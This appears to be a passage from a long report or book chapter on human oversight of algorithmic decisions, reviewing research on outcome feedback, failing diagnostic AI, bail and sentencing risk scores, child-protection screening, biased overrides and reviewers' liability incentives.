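Even a loan officer with plenty of time for each application has to know which of the software's refusals deserve a closer look. Officers can learn this from experience only if they get *outcome feedback*, which means finding out after a decision what the right answer was. Over the years, an officer who gets this feedback may notice that the software is often wrong about seasonal businesses and rarely wrong about dentists. Otherwise, when the officer disagrees with the software's recommendation, there is no way to learn which of them was wrong.

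### Speed, accuracy and completeness

Feedback is most useful when it arrives soon, is correct, and covers the cases the reviewer turned down as well as those that went ahead.

When a radiologist accepts an AI's suggestion that a shadow on a mammogram looks malignant, the patient has a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of the tissue. The result is rarely wrong, and it usually arrives while the radiologist can still look up the image and remember what seemed suspicious. But doctors don't biopsy breasts that look healthy, so the radiologist hears about false alarms quickly and about missed cancers much later or never.

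A loan default takes longer to appear. An officer who decides ten applications a week will have made about 500 more decisions before the first loan is a year old, and by then the bank may have replaced the software. A single default is also harder to interpret. If the software correctly gave a borrower a 10 percent chance of defaulting and the borrower defaulted, the software made no mistake. The officer would need roughly 100 outcomes to be fairly sure that loans rated at 10 percent don't default 20 percent of the time.

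A call screener who closes a report about a child without sending anyone may never find out whether that decision was right. If nobody calls again, it could mean that the child is safe or that nobody noticed the harm. A second call may come months later and reach a different screener, and the new report is itself only an allegation.

### Ten studies out of 74

Most experiments on human review leave out feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants could learn in the 74 studies from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. In the typical study, people attended one session with no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues then compared synergy, the advantage of human and AI together over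 the better of the two alone, with and without this feedback.

| Experimental conditions | Results | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right. Both intervals for feedback include zero, so the data don't establish that people with feedback outperform the better of human and AI. The evidence is stronger that explanations without feedback are associated with worse results than the human or the AI would have achieved alone. Feedback was associated with a 0.60 increase in synergy (0 to 0.94) among studies with explanations, but made no detectable difference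 among studies without them.

This makes sense if people can use explanations to learn when the AI tends to be wrong. In one of the tasks, people judged whether beer reviews were positive. If the AI highlights the words it relied on, someone who learns the right answer after each review may notice that it tends to be wrong when it highlights a joke. Without the answers, the highlighted words mostly make the AI look thorough.

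None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the researchers could only compare across studies, which also differ in tasks and participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each moderator from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That helps, but there are only 24 results, from a handful of studies. The tasks in the studies with feedback included predicting reoffending, classifying images of livers, screening baggage and predicting basketball games, but none involved lending.

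Nearly all the feedback also came immediately after each case, which almost never happens in a bank or a child-protection agency, so the figures for feedback describe unusually good conditions for learning. But most studies reported average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before people had learned anything, so the benefit for an experienced user could be larger.

At least one set of experiments outside the meta-analysis did vary feedback. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), outcome feedback moved people further towards the AI's predictions, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in each of two experiments. Explanations had a smaller and less reliable effect. But following an AI more is an improvement only if people do so in the right cases. Without feedback, people may not learn much. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026),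 an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, gave no feedback and found no learning over time in the group as a whole.

### An AI that gets worse

An AI can also become less accurate after a hospital buys it, for example because a new scanner produces slightly different images. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

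Participants read that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. The researchers then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90 percent on the first ten recordings to 60 percent on the next ten, 50 percent on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken down. They gave participants no feedback on the right answers.

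Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants caught 58 percent of its errors there, compared with the 50 percent they would have caught by guessing. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

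Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's answer, a technique psychologists call *cognitive forcing*. Researchers often recommend it against automation bias, because someone who has already formed a view should find it easier to notice a bad recommendation. In the last block, these participants were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. This gap could be due to chance, since each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the experiment doesn't show that cognitive forcing does harm, but it does make a large benefit in this block unlikely.

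As the AI deteriorated, the answers people gave before seeing its suggestions stayed about as accurate, but people became less confident in them. They seem to have taken the growing number of disagreements with the AI as evidence that their own answers were wrong.

This was a reasonable conclusion given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician judges 80 percent of the recordings correctly and believes that the AI judges 96 percent correctly, and that their errors are independent. The AI would then be right and the physician wrong in 19.2 percent of cases (0.96 × 0.20), and the physician would be right and the AI wrong in 3.2 percent (0.04 × 0.80). When they disagree, the odds are therefore six to one that the AI is right. A physician who reasons this way will give up a correct answer each time the broken AI contradicts it.

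They could have noticed from the number of disagreements that the AI had become less accurate. This physician should expect to disagree with a 96-percent-accurate AI on two recordings in ten, but would disagree on eight in ten in the last block. To notice the change, people have to keep count and consider that the accuracy figure they were given may no longer be true.

Feedback would have made the problem much easier to see. The AI made four errors in the second block of ten recordings. A 96-percent-accurate AI would make four or more errors in ten cases less than once in 2,000 times, so a physician who saw the right answers would have had strong evidence of a fault by the twentieth recording.

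The decline was much steeper than most real ones. The last block also combined two faults, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one affected participants. Participants had no patient to examine. A radiologist or cardiologist in a hospital would have more information, but would probably face a subtler fault and have other work waiting.

### Physicians who saw every outcome

Immediate feedback does not guarantee learning. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with a total of 223 people who said they worked as physicians. Each participant treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

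The AI's labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, it raised the chance of recovery from 20 to 70 percent. In the second, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

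| | Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | Effective drug, "less sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians believed the labels despite 60 outcomes that contradicted them, and in the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked. Their general opinion of AI did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug in the first experiment, and the researchers did not ask about it in the second.

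The physicians' own choices probably made the labels look right. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and about 14 in the second. A physician who remembered only which group did better would conclude that the AI was right, but that group did better only because more of its patients were treated. To find the error, the physician had to compare just the treated patients in each group, 70 percent of whom recovered whatever their label.

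In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, a very small group to compare with the 16 or so who took the drug and got better.

Some physicians may also have misread the rating scale. If they answered with the share of treated patients who recovered, they would have said 70, which is close to their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients in both experiments. But this would not explain why they rated the drug about 20 points lower for the other patients. Vinas and colleagues also point out that most physicians learn to follow established classifications and may have assumed this one had already been validated. Every group received feedback, so the physicians' ratings might have been even less accurate without it.

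A hospital could do the comparison for its physicians by showing them four recovery rates, for treated and untreated patients under each label. In these experiments, those rates would have made the error much easier to see than 60 results shown one after another.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even a perfect summary can't include missing outcomes, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases:

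| Judge's decision | Would commit a new crime if released | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Released (700) | 140 | 560 |
| Detained (300) | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the judge's 1,000 decisions, 860 were correct if all 300 detained defendants would have committed crimes if released, and 560 were correct if none would have. The judge's accuracy is therefore between 56 and 86 percent, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow the range.

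Missing outcomes also distort what reviewers learn. Judges and lenders find out when they were too lenient, but not when they were too strict. A reviewer who learns only from visible mistakes will probably become too strict, as the worse judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did after a violent crime.

The same gap can leave an error in the software uncorrected. Suppose a bank's model wrongly treats seasonal businesses as bad risks, and officers accept all its refusals. The bank then never lends to these businesses, so it doesn't collect the repayment records it would need to correct the model. When an officer overrides a refusal and makes the loan, the bank gets one of those records.

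### How one trial can compare judge, tool and both

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, shows that researchers can measure whether a recommendation helps a judge even when some outcomes are unknown. In the trial, they have to randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees the recommendation.

Suppose the judge in the table decided those 1,000 cases without the AI. In another 1,000 cases, chosen at random, the judge sees the AI's recommendation and releases 720 people, of whom 135 commit a new crime and 585 do not. Anyone can see from these counts that releases leading to a new crime fell from 140 to 135.

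Researchers can calculate how much the number of unnecessary detentions changed, even though the total is unknown. Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would not commit a crime if released. If this number is N, the judge without the AI released 560 of these people and detained N − 560. With the AI, the judge released 585 and detained N − 585, which is 25 fewer whatever N is. The recommendation therefore prevented about 30 unnecessary detentions per 1,000 cases.

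The AI alone is harder to assess, because it never made the decisions. But researchers can calculate what it would have recommended in every case. Where it agreed with the judge, both were right or both were wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. Where it recommended detention and the judge released the person, the outcome shows which of them was right. The answer is uncertain only where the AI recommended release and the judge detained the person. Researchers can assume first that the AI was right in all of these cases and then that it was wrong in all of them, which gives upper and lower limits on the difference in accuracy between the AI and the judge.

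The method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing it in one case does not change how the judge decides the next. The second assumption conflicts with the hope that reviewers learn. If a judge learned useful habits from the tool and applied them to the cases without it, the trial would understate how much the tool helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, partly to make such carry-over less of a concern.

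### The Dane County result

The researchers applied the method to 1,891 cases from the Dane County bail trial. Judges there either require cash bail or release the person on a signature. Some people pay the bail and leave, so requiring cash bail does not always lead to detention.

The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about the person's criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The main analysis counted cash bail as correct if the person would have committed a new crime after being released without bail.

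Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when they didn't see it and 24 percent when they did, according to the counts in an earlier version of the paper. So the tool influenced the judges, but their decisions did not improve. The differences in total errors, unnecessary cash bail and releases that led to a new crime were all statistically insignificant. The judges also did not seem to choose the right recommendations to override.

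The 943 cases decided without the recommendation illustrate how the judges compare with the tool alone. In 195 of them, the tool favoured cash bail and the judge released the person without it. In 89, the tool favoured release without cash bail and the judge imposed it. Suppose a quarter of the 195 went on to commit a new crime, which is about the rate in the whole sample. The tool would have been right about 49 of them and wrong about 146, which is 97 more errors than the judges made. Across both groups, the tool would have made 8 more errors than the judges if it was right about all of the other 89, and 186 more if it was wrong about all of them.

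The published limits also use the other half of the trial and allow for random error. They show that the tool alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, but the evidence on total errors is weaker. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime, the judges were clearly better than the tool. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, the data don't show which was better. Llama 3, a language model now far out of date, also recommended too much cash bail when given the same facts.

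Angelova and colleagues found that an algorithm beat 90 percent of judges when the two were compared at the same release rate, so their finding may not contradict this one. In the Dane County cases that judges decided without the tool, it recommended cash bail in 36 percent and the judges required cash bail in 25 percent. The tool may rank people by risk fairly well but recommend bail too often. If so, the county could improve it by changing the formula.

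Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where showing the recommendation would help, and found it worth showing only for people with high scores on all three risks. The best rule would have reduced errors by just one percentage point. They used interim data from one county and describe the results as an illustration of the method.

### What an organisation can do

An organisation can pool the outcomes of many reviewers and notice faults that none of them could see alone. Suppose an AI's accuracy drops from 95 to 85 percent. A radiologist who learns the outcome of 20 cases a week will see about three errors instead of one, a difference that could easily be bad luck. A hospital group with 1,000 outcomes a week will see about 150 instead of 50. For this reason, Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor systems themselves and not leave it to physicians.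 In an interview with Michigan Law, the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues for monitoring how well the human and the AI perform together.

One way to get outcomes sooner is an *audit sample*, a random set of past cases that another expert decides again. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's proposal that experts check random samples of a medical AI's work once it is on the market. To measure what the reviewer adds, the sample has to include both accepted and overridden recommendations. The auditor should not see the AI's answer or the reviewer's decision, because either could sway the auditor too.

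Audits need large samples to measure how often reviewers catch the AI's errors. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, a random sample of 400 cases contains only about 20 wrong recommendations. If the reviewers caught eight of these, their true catch rate could be between about 20 and 60 percent. A hospital can get a better estimate by auditing more of the cases where errors are likely and adjusting the estimate for this. But an audit works best where an expert can settle the answer from the file, as with a scan. A second loan officer can check whether the first one overlooked a document, but also doesn't know whether the borrower will repay.

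*Seeded test cases* measure the catch rate more directly. The organisation inserts cases with known answers into the reviewer's normal work and attaches a wrong recommendation to some of them. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the heart-sound study, proposes that executives use such tests to measure how often reviewers catch errors. With a hundred seeded errors, a measured catch rate of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The software has to stop a seeded case before it affects a real patient or applicant, and it can then tell the reviewer the right answer immediately. This gives loan officers and caseworkers quick feedback that their ordinary work lacks.

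The results will be misleading if the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert, so their catch rate could fall if the tests stopped. A bank that takes its test cases from old loans can use only applicants it approved. It can avoid this limit by seeding wrong inputs, such as another person's debts in an applicant's file, where the mistake is clear whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The miscalculated scores in Allegheny County were an accidental test of this kind, and the call screeners did fairly well.

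An organisation can learn about wrongful refusals only by following up some of the cases it would normally reject. A bank could approve small loans for a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. If it lent 1,000 euros each to 200 of them and 20 percent defaulted, it would lose at most 40,000 euros, less the interest the others paid. It would then know the default rate for such applicants to within about 6 percentage points. A hospital could wait six months and then check on a random sample of patients whose scans the AI and the radiologist had both called clear.

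A child-protection agency could visit a random sample of the families whose reports it would otherwise close. This would be the most informative follow-up, since the agency currently learns so little about these children, but each visit puts a family through an investigation that the screener thought unnecessary. The agency could limit the sample to borderline reports, where screeners often disagree anyway. A court can hardly release people at random whom a judge considers dangerous, so it has to compare strict judges with lenient ones, as Angelova and colleagues did.

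## When overrides treat people unequally

A bank that measures how often its officers catch the software's errors usually gets one figure for all applicants. That figure can look good even if officers correct mistakes for one group and leave similar mistakes in place for another. This may not show up in the override rate either, because an override can turn a refusal into an approval or the reverse.

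### Identical scores, unequal decisions

Suppose software scores 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, it recommends approving 600 people and refusing 400, and both kinds of recommendation are correct 80 percent of the time. Loan officers override 100 recommendations in each group, and half of their overrides are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals the software recommends | 600 | 600 |
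| Refusals that officers change to approvals | 80 | 20 |
| Approvals that officers change to refusals | 20 | 80 |
| Final approvals | 660 | 540 |
| Correct decisions | 800 | 800 |
| Good applicants wrongly refused | 50 | 110 |
| Bad risks wrongly approved | 150 | 90 |

In both groups, the override rate is 10 percent, the catch rate is 25 percent, the false override rate is 6.25 percent and accuracy is 80 percent. Yet the officers' approval rate is 12 percentage points higher for group A than for group B. Each group contains 560 good applicants, and the officers refuse 9 percent of those in A and 20 percent of those in B.

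To see the difference, the bank has to calculate the catch rate separately for each group and each kind of recommendation. Officers catch half of the software's wrong refusals in group A and one in eight in group B. The catch rate for wrong refusals is the hardest for a bank to measure because outcomes are missing.

Overrides in opposite directions can also remove a gap between groups. Suppose the software had recommended approving 660 people in A and 540 in B, although the groups were equally creditworthy. If officers reversed 80 approvals and 20 refusals in A, and 20 approvals and 80 refusals in B, they would approve 600 people in each group.

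Unequal overrides don't prove prejudice. If group A were recent immigrants whose earlier credit history was missing from the software's data, officers who learned about that history would have good reason to overturn more of the group's refusals.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

The pattern in the table could come from *selective adherence*, which means following a recommendation more readily when it matches one's stereotypes or prior beliefs. Researchers in the Netherlands tested for it by showing people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

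The first experiment found no sign of automation bias, as people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with about 900 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference, so the problem was how people use advice in general.

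A third experiment found no selective adherence among more than 1,300 civil servants, the group whose decisions matter most. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

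People may also favour advice that fits their own view of a case, whatever group the person being assessed belongs to. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgment, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers will reject some faulty recommendations, but a biased officer is also least likely to follow a fair system when it disagrees with them, which is the only time it could correct their bias.

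Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* reports an American experiment in which lay people used risk scores differently depending on the defendant's race. Seeing the scores led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for White ones.

A risk score can widen a gap between groups even if people treat everyone with the same score alike. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 lay participants to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. In the pretrial cases, seeing a risk assessment made people more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. If one group has higher scores on average, giving more weight to risk leads to more detentions in that group. In the loan cases, the risk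 assessment made people more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 percent.

### Leniency in Virginia's courts

Judges in Virginia overrode a risk score mainly to protect young defendants. In July 2002, the state introduced the score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would normally go to jail or prison. The score was the sum of points for factors such as age, sex, employment and criminal record. If it fell below a cut-off, chosen to cover the lowest-risk quarter, the judge's worksheet had a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment, such as probation. Judges followed this recommendation less than half the time.

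Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Judges responded to the score, and defendants just inside the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just outside it. But the overall incarceration rate stayed the same, which means judges became harsher towards people without the recommendation.

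Defendants under 23 tended to get high risk scores because young people reoffend more. After the state introduced the score, their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences became about 12 percent longer, relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, these increases were 15 percentage points and 53 percent. The judges' discretion therefore prevented most of the harm to young defendants.

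Those overrides were not necessarily mistakes about risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A judge may therefore think it just to release a high-risk 20-year-old, even though the score would count that as an error. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the paper, conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

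The results on race are harder to interpret. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed the sentencing gap between Black and White defendants, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 12 percent relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts that seemed to respond most to the score, Black defendants' sentences rose relative to White defendants', partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards White defendants with high scores. When no alternative was recommended, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant one to a Black defendant than to a White defendant with a similar score and sentencing guideline. The difference was not statistically significant among defendants who had the recommendation.

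Differences between courts can also create a racial gap, even if every judge is even-handed. If the courts that follow recommendations for leniency have mostly White defendants, White defendants will benefit more. Stevenson and Doleac cite evidence that such regional differences largely explain why racial gaps grew after Kentucky courts adopted risk tools for bail decisions.

A later analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions did find a racial gap among defendants recommended for alternatives to jail. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that the management scholar Yi-Jen Ho found judges disproportionately declined to offer those alternatives to Black defendants. Black defendants were 6 percent less likely to get probation than otherwise similar defendants, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. The recommendations narrowed the gap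 between men and women, because judges had previously treated women more leniently.

Ho reports that about 14 percent of offenders reoffended when the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration and the judge agreed, compared with 26 percent when the judge chose incarceration instead. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges decided whom to incarcerate, so the figures could also mean that they identified riskier defendants using information the tool lacked. The racial gap raises the same uncertainty, so to show that the overrides were discriminatory, researchers would need to establish that the Black defendants whom judges incarcerated were no riskier than the White defendants to whom they gave probation.

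### A default that narrowed a racial gap

In Allegheny County, racial gaps in child protection shrank after call screeners began to use a risk score. Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed 79,725 reports that screeners decided on between 2010 and 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. After adjustment for risk scores and report details, the gap before the tool was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.1.

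The gap fell most for reports with scores above 17, by 6 points, or 65 percent. Most of these reports triggered the high-risk default, which screeners could not override alone. The tool also increased the overall share of high-scoring reports that the county investigated. These results suggest that screeners had previously given White families with high scores the benefit of the doubt more often, and that the default made this harder.

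The gap for all reports fell sharply in the year the tool was introduced, then partly returned. For high-scoring reports, the reduction seems to have lasted. If the score alone had changed how screeners thought about families, there would be little reason for the effect to last only for those reports, so the default probably explains much of the lasting reduction.

Changing which families investigators visited could also affect which children a court removed. To estimate this effect, Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports of abuse, which the county always investigates, as a comparison group. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about half. This result is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is weaker than the evidence on investigations.

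A smaller gap in investigation rates is not always an improvement, because one group of children may be in more danger than another. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also estimated the *unwarranted disparity*, the difference in investigation rates between Black and White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. This disparity fell from about 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. They had to approximate future maltreatment by whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months, which depends on decisions by officials who may be biased.

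Screeners also made fewer of the most serious mistakes, in which they closed a report and the child was placed in foster care within six months. These cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of all reports for White children, and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children. Both groups benefited, but such cases remained more than twice as common among Black children.

The analysis of investigations compares the years before and after the tool was introduced, so another change in 2016 could explain some of the result. But that change would also have to explain why the gap shrank most where the default applied.

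Evidence from other places is mixed. Grimon and Mills also found smaller racial gaps in their trial, but only 4 percent of the children in that county's system were Black. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reviews two studies of tools that agencies use after deciding to investigate. One study, of 121 American counties, found narrower racial gaps but possibly more intervention in low-income families. The other, of counties in one state, found that differences between richer and poorer families grew in some counties and shrank in others. An agency that checks only for racial disparities could therefore miss a growing disparity by income.

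Haim and Vaithianathan's own study suggests that such effects may fade. In a large western county, a technical limitation let teams see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Seeing the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports, mostly in the first months, but made no detectable difference for higher-risk ones.

### Marks that are too low

The direction of an error can affect how readily people correct it, which matters if software makes one kind of error more often about some people than others. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI, and a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were correct. About half the teachers saw an exercise with four correct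 answers, which deserved 8, and the rest saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. All the teachers then gave their own marks.

| Average distance from the deserved mark | Colleague proposed the 5 | AI proposed the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed mark too low (pupil deserved 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Proposed mark too high (pupil deserved 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The proposed mark was always three points too low or too high. Teachers corrected only about half of the error when the mark was too low, and less when it was too high. They corrected the low mark less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate this gap at 0.30 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22 percent of the error that remained when a colleague had proposed the mark. Without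 the adjustment, the gap is 0.20 points, or 14 percent.

The AI label made no significant difference for marks that were too high. The confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect of 0.30 points in either direction remains possible. In a separate test on all the teachers together, however, the effect of the label depended on the direction of the error.

Goulas and colleagues use "fairness gap" to mean the distance between a pupil's mark and the deserved mark. The term does not refer to a gap between groups of pupils, which the experiment did not compare. The behaviour it found would lead to unequal treatment if, for example, an AI tended to give unfairly low marks to pupils writing in a second language, because teachers would correct less of the error than if a colleague had made it.

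The reason for the effect is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers seeing the AI as competent when it was strict. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The researchers asked teachers about ability only after they had given their marks, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the AI to fit what they had just done.

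The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these teachers and others are uncertain, but they give schools no reason to assume that the staff most confident with technology will be best at checking an AI.

The error was easy to find, since teachers could work out the right mark by counting the correct answers. Those who left the mark too low may have treated the proposal as a reasonable starting point, or thought that marking involves more than counting. The experiment therefore shows how the label affected teachers' willingness to correct an error more than their ability to find one. Errors are harder to find in the marking of real essays, which have no list of correct answers.

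### Bias that no single case reveals

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between loan or job applicants with the help of AI recommendations. Some used an AI that discriminated by gender, and others used one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those with the fair AI made less biased choices, but their own prejudices still affected their decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

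These professionals may have had no way to tell which kind of AI they were using. Discrimination is a pattern across many cases, and a reviewer sees one case at a time. Suppose software recommends refusing 45 percent of qualified women and 35 percent of equally qualified men. An officer who sees ten of each in a week would see, on average, 4.5 refusals for the women and 3.5 for the men. Chance alone often produces a larger difference, and each refusal may look reasonable. The bank could find the pattern by pooling a few thousand recommendations.

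The same problem can arise in medicine if an AI reads scans less accurately for some patients. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people classified simulated tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. People made almost no errors on most samples. But the AI was consistently wrong about samples with a 40/60 mix, and people who saw its recommendations made more errors on them than people who worked alone. Some kept making the same mistake when they no longer had the AI's recommendations. If a skin-cancer tool regularly misjudged moles on dark skin, doctors who used it might repeat its errors and perhaps keep making them without it.

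The samples did not represent different groups of patients, so these experiments can't show whether clinicians override the AI more readily for some patients than for others. To find out, a hospital would have to compare how often clinicians catch the AI's errors in each group. Suppose 10 percent of its patients belong to a minority, the AI is right 95 percent of the time for everyone, and radiologists catch 40 percent of its errors for minority patients and 50 percent for the rest. The hospital would need about 2,100 wrong recommendations, or roughly 43,000 scans with known answers, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. It would need far fewer if it used test cases with planted errors and varied the patient's recorded race or sex while keeping the image the same.

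### Fairer than the software, or fairer than people

Whether reviewers add or remove bias depends on the decisions they replace. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people with the fair AI made more biased choices than the AI would have made alone. In child protection, by contrast, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that disparities were substantially smaller when people made decisions with the algorithm than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

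Rittenhouse and colleagues found a smaller gap in the screeners' decisions with the tool than in the decisions people made before it existed. People and the algorithm together may therefore have been fairer than either alone. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues call a similar comparison with the algorithm alone purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to decide without people. The size of the gap the algorithm would have produced also depends on the score at which it would have ordered an investigation.

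The reviewers in these studies seem to have reduced unfairness in two ways. Some could see that a score did not fit the family in front of them, and others, such as the Virginia judges, applied a principle that the score did not account for. Neither approach helps much when software treats one group slightly but consistently more harshly, because no individual case looks wrong and the reviewer may share the bias.

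An organisation can limit prejudice by making overrides harder, as Allegheny did for high-scoring reports, but this also prevents overrides that protect people. If Virginia had made its judges follow every recommendation, they could not have treated White defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same score, but they would also have sent many more young people to jail. A state could instead require judges to give a reason for each override and publish the results by race and age. Judges could then still be lenient, and the public could see who benefits.

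## Liability, incentives and the legal duty to review

Reviewers have a personal stake in the decisions they review, so the safest choice for them may not be the best one for the patient, the borrower or the public. A radiologist may be sued over a missed bleed, and a loan officer may lose a bonus over a default. A judge who has to explain each override of a recommendation in public has more to lose if one ends badly.

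### When accepting is the safe choice

Suppose an AI tool flags a possible bleed on a head scan. The radiologist thinks the bright spot is a harmless calcium deposit and puts the chance of a bleed at 5 percent. Accepting the flag means a second scan, which does one unit of harm in money, time and worry if there is no bleed. Overriding it does ten units of harm to the patient if there is one. The radiologist would also face a lawsuit or a damaged reputation for missing a bleed that the AI had found, and counts this as another 20 units.

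| Radiologist's choice | Cost if there is a bleed (5% chance) | Cost if there is no bleed (95% chance) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the flag and order a second scan | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Override it, counting only harm to the patient | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Override it, counting the blame as well | 30 | 0 | 1.50 |

Overriding the AI is better for the patient. But once the radiologist takes blame into account, accepting the AI's recommendation becomes the better choice for them, even though they are 95 percent sure it is wrong.

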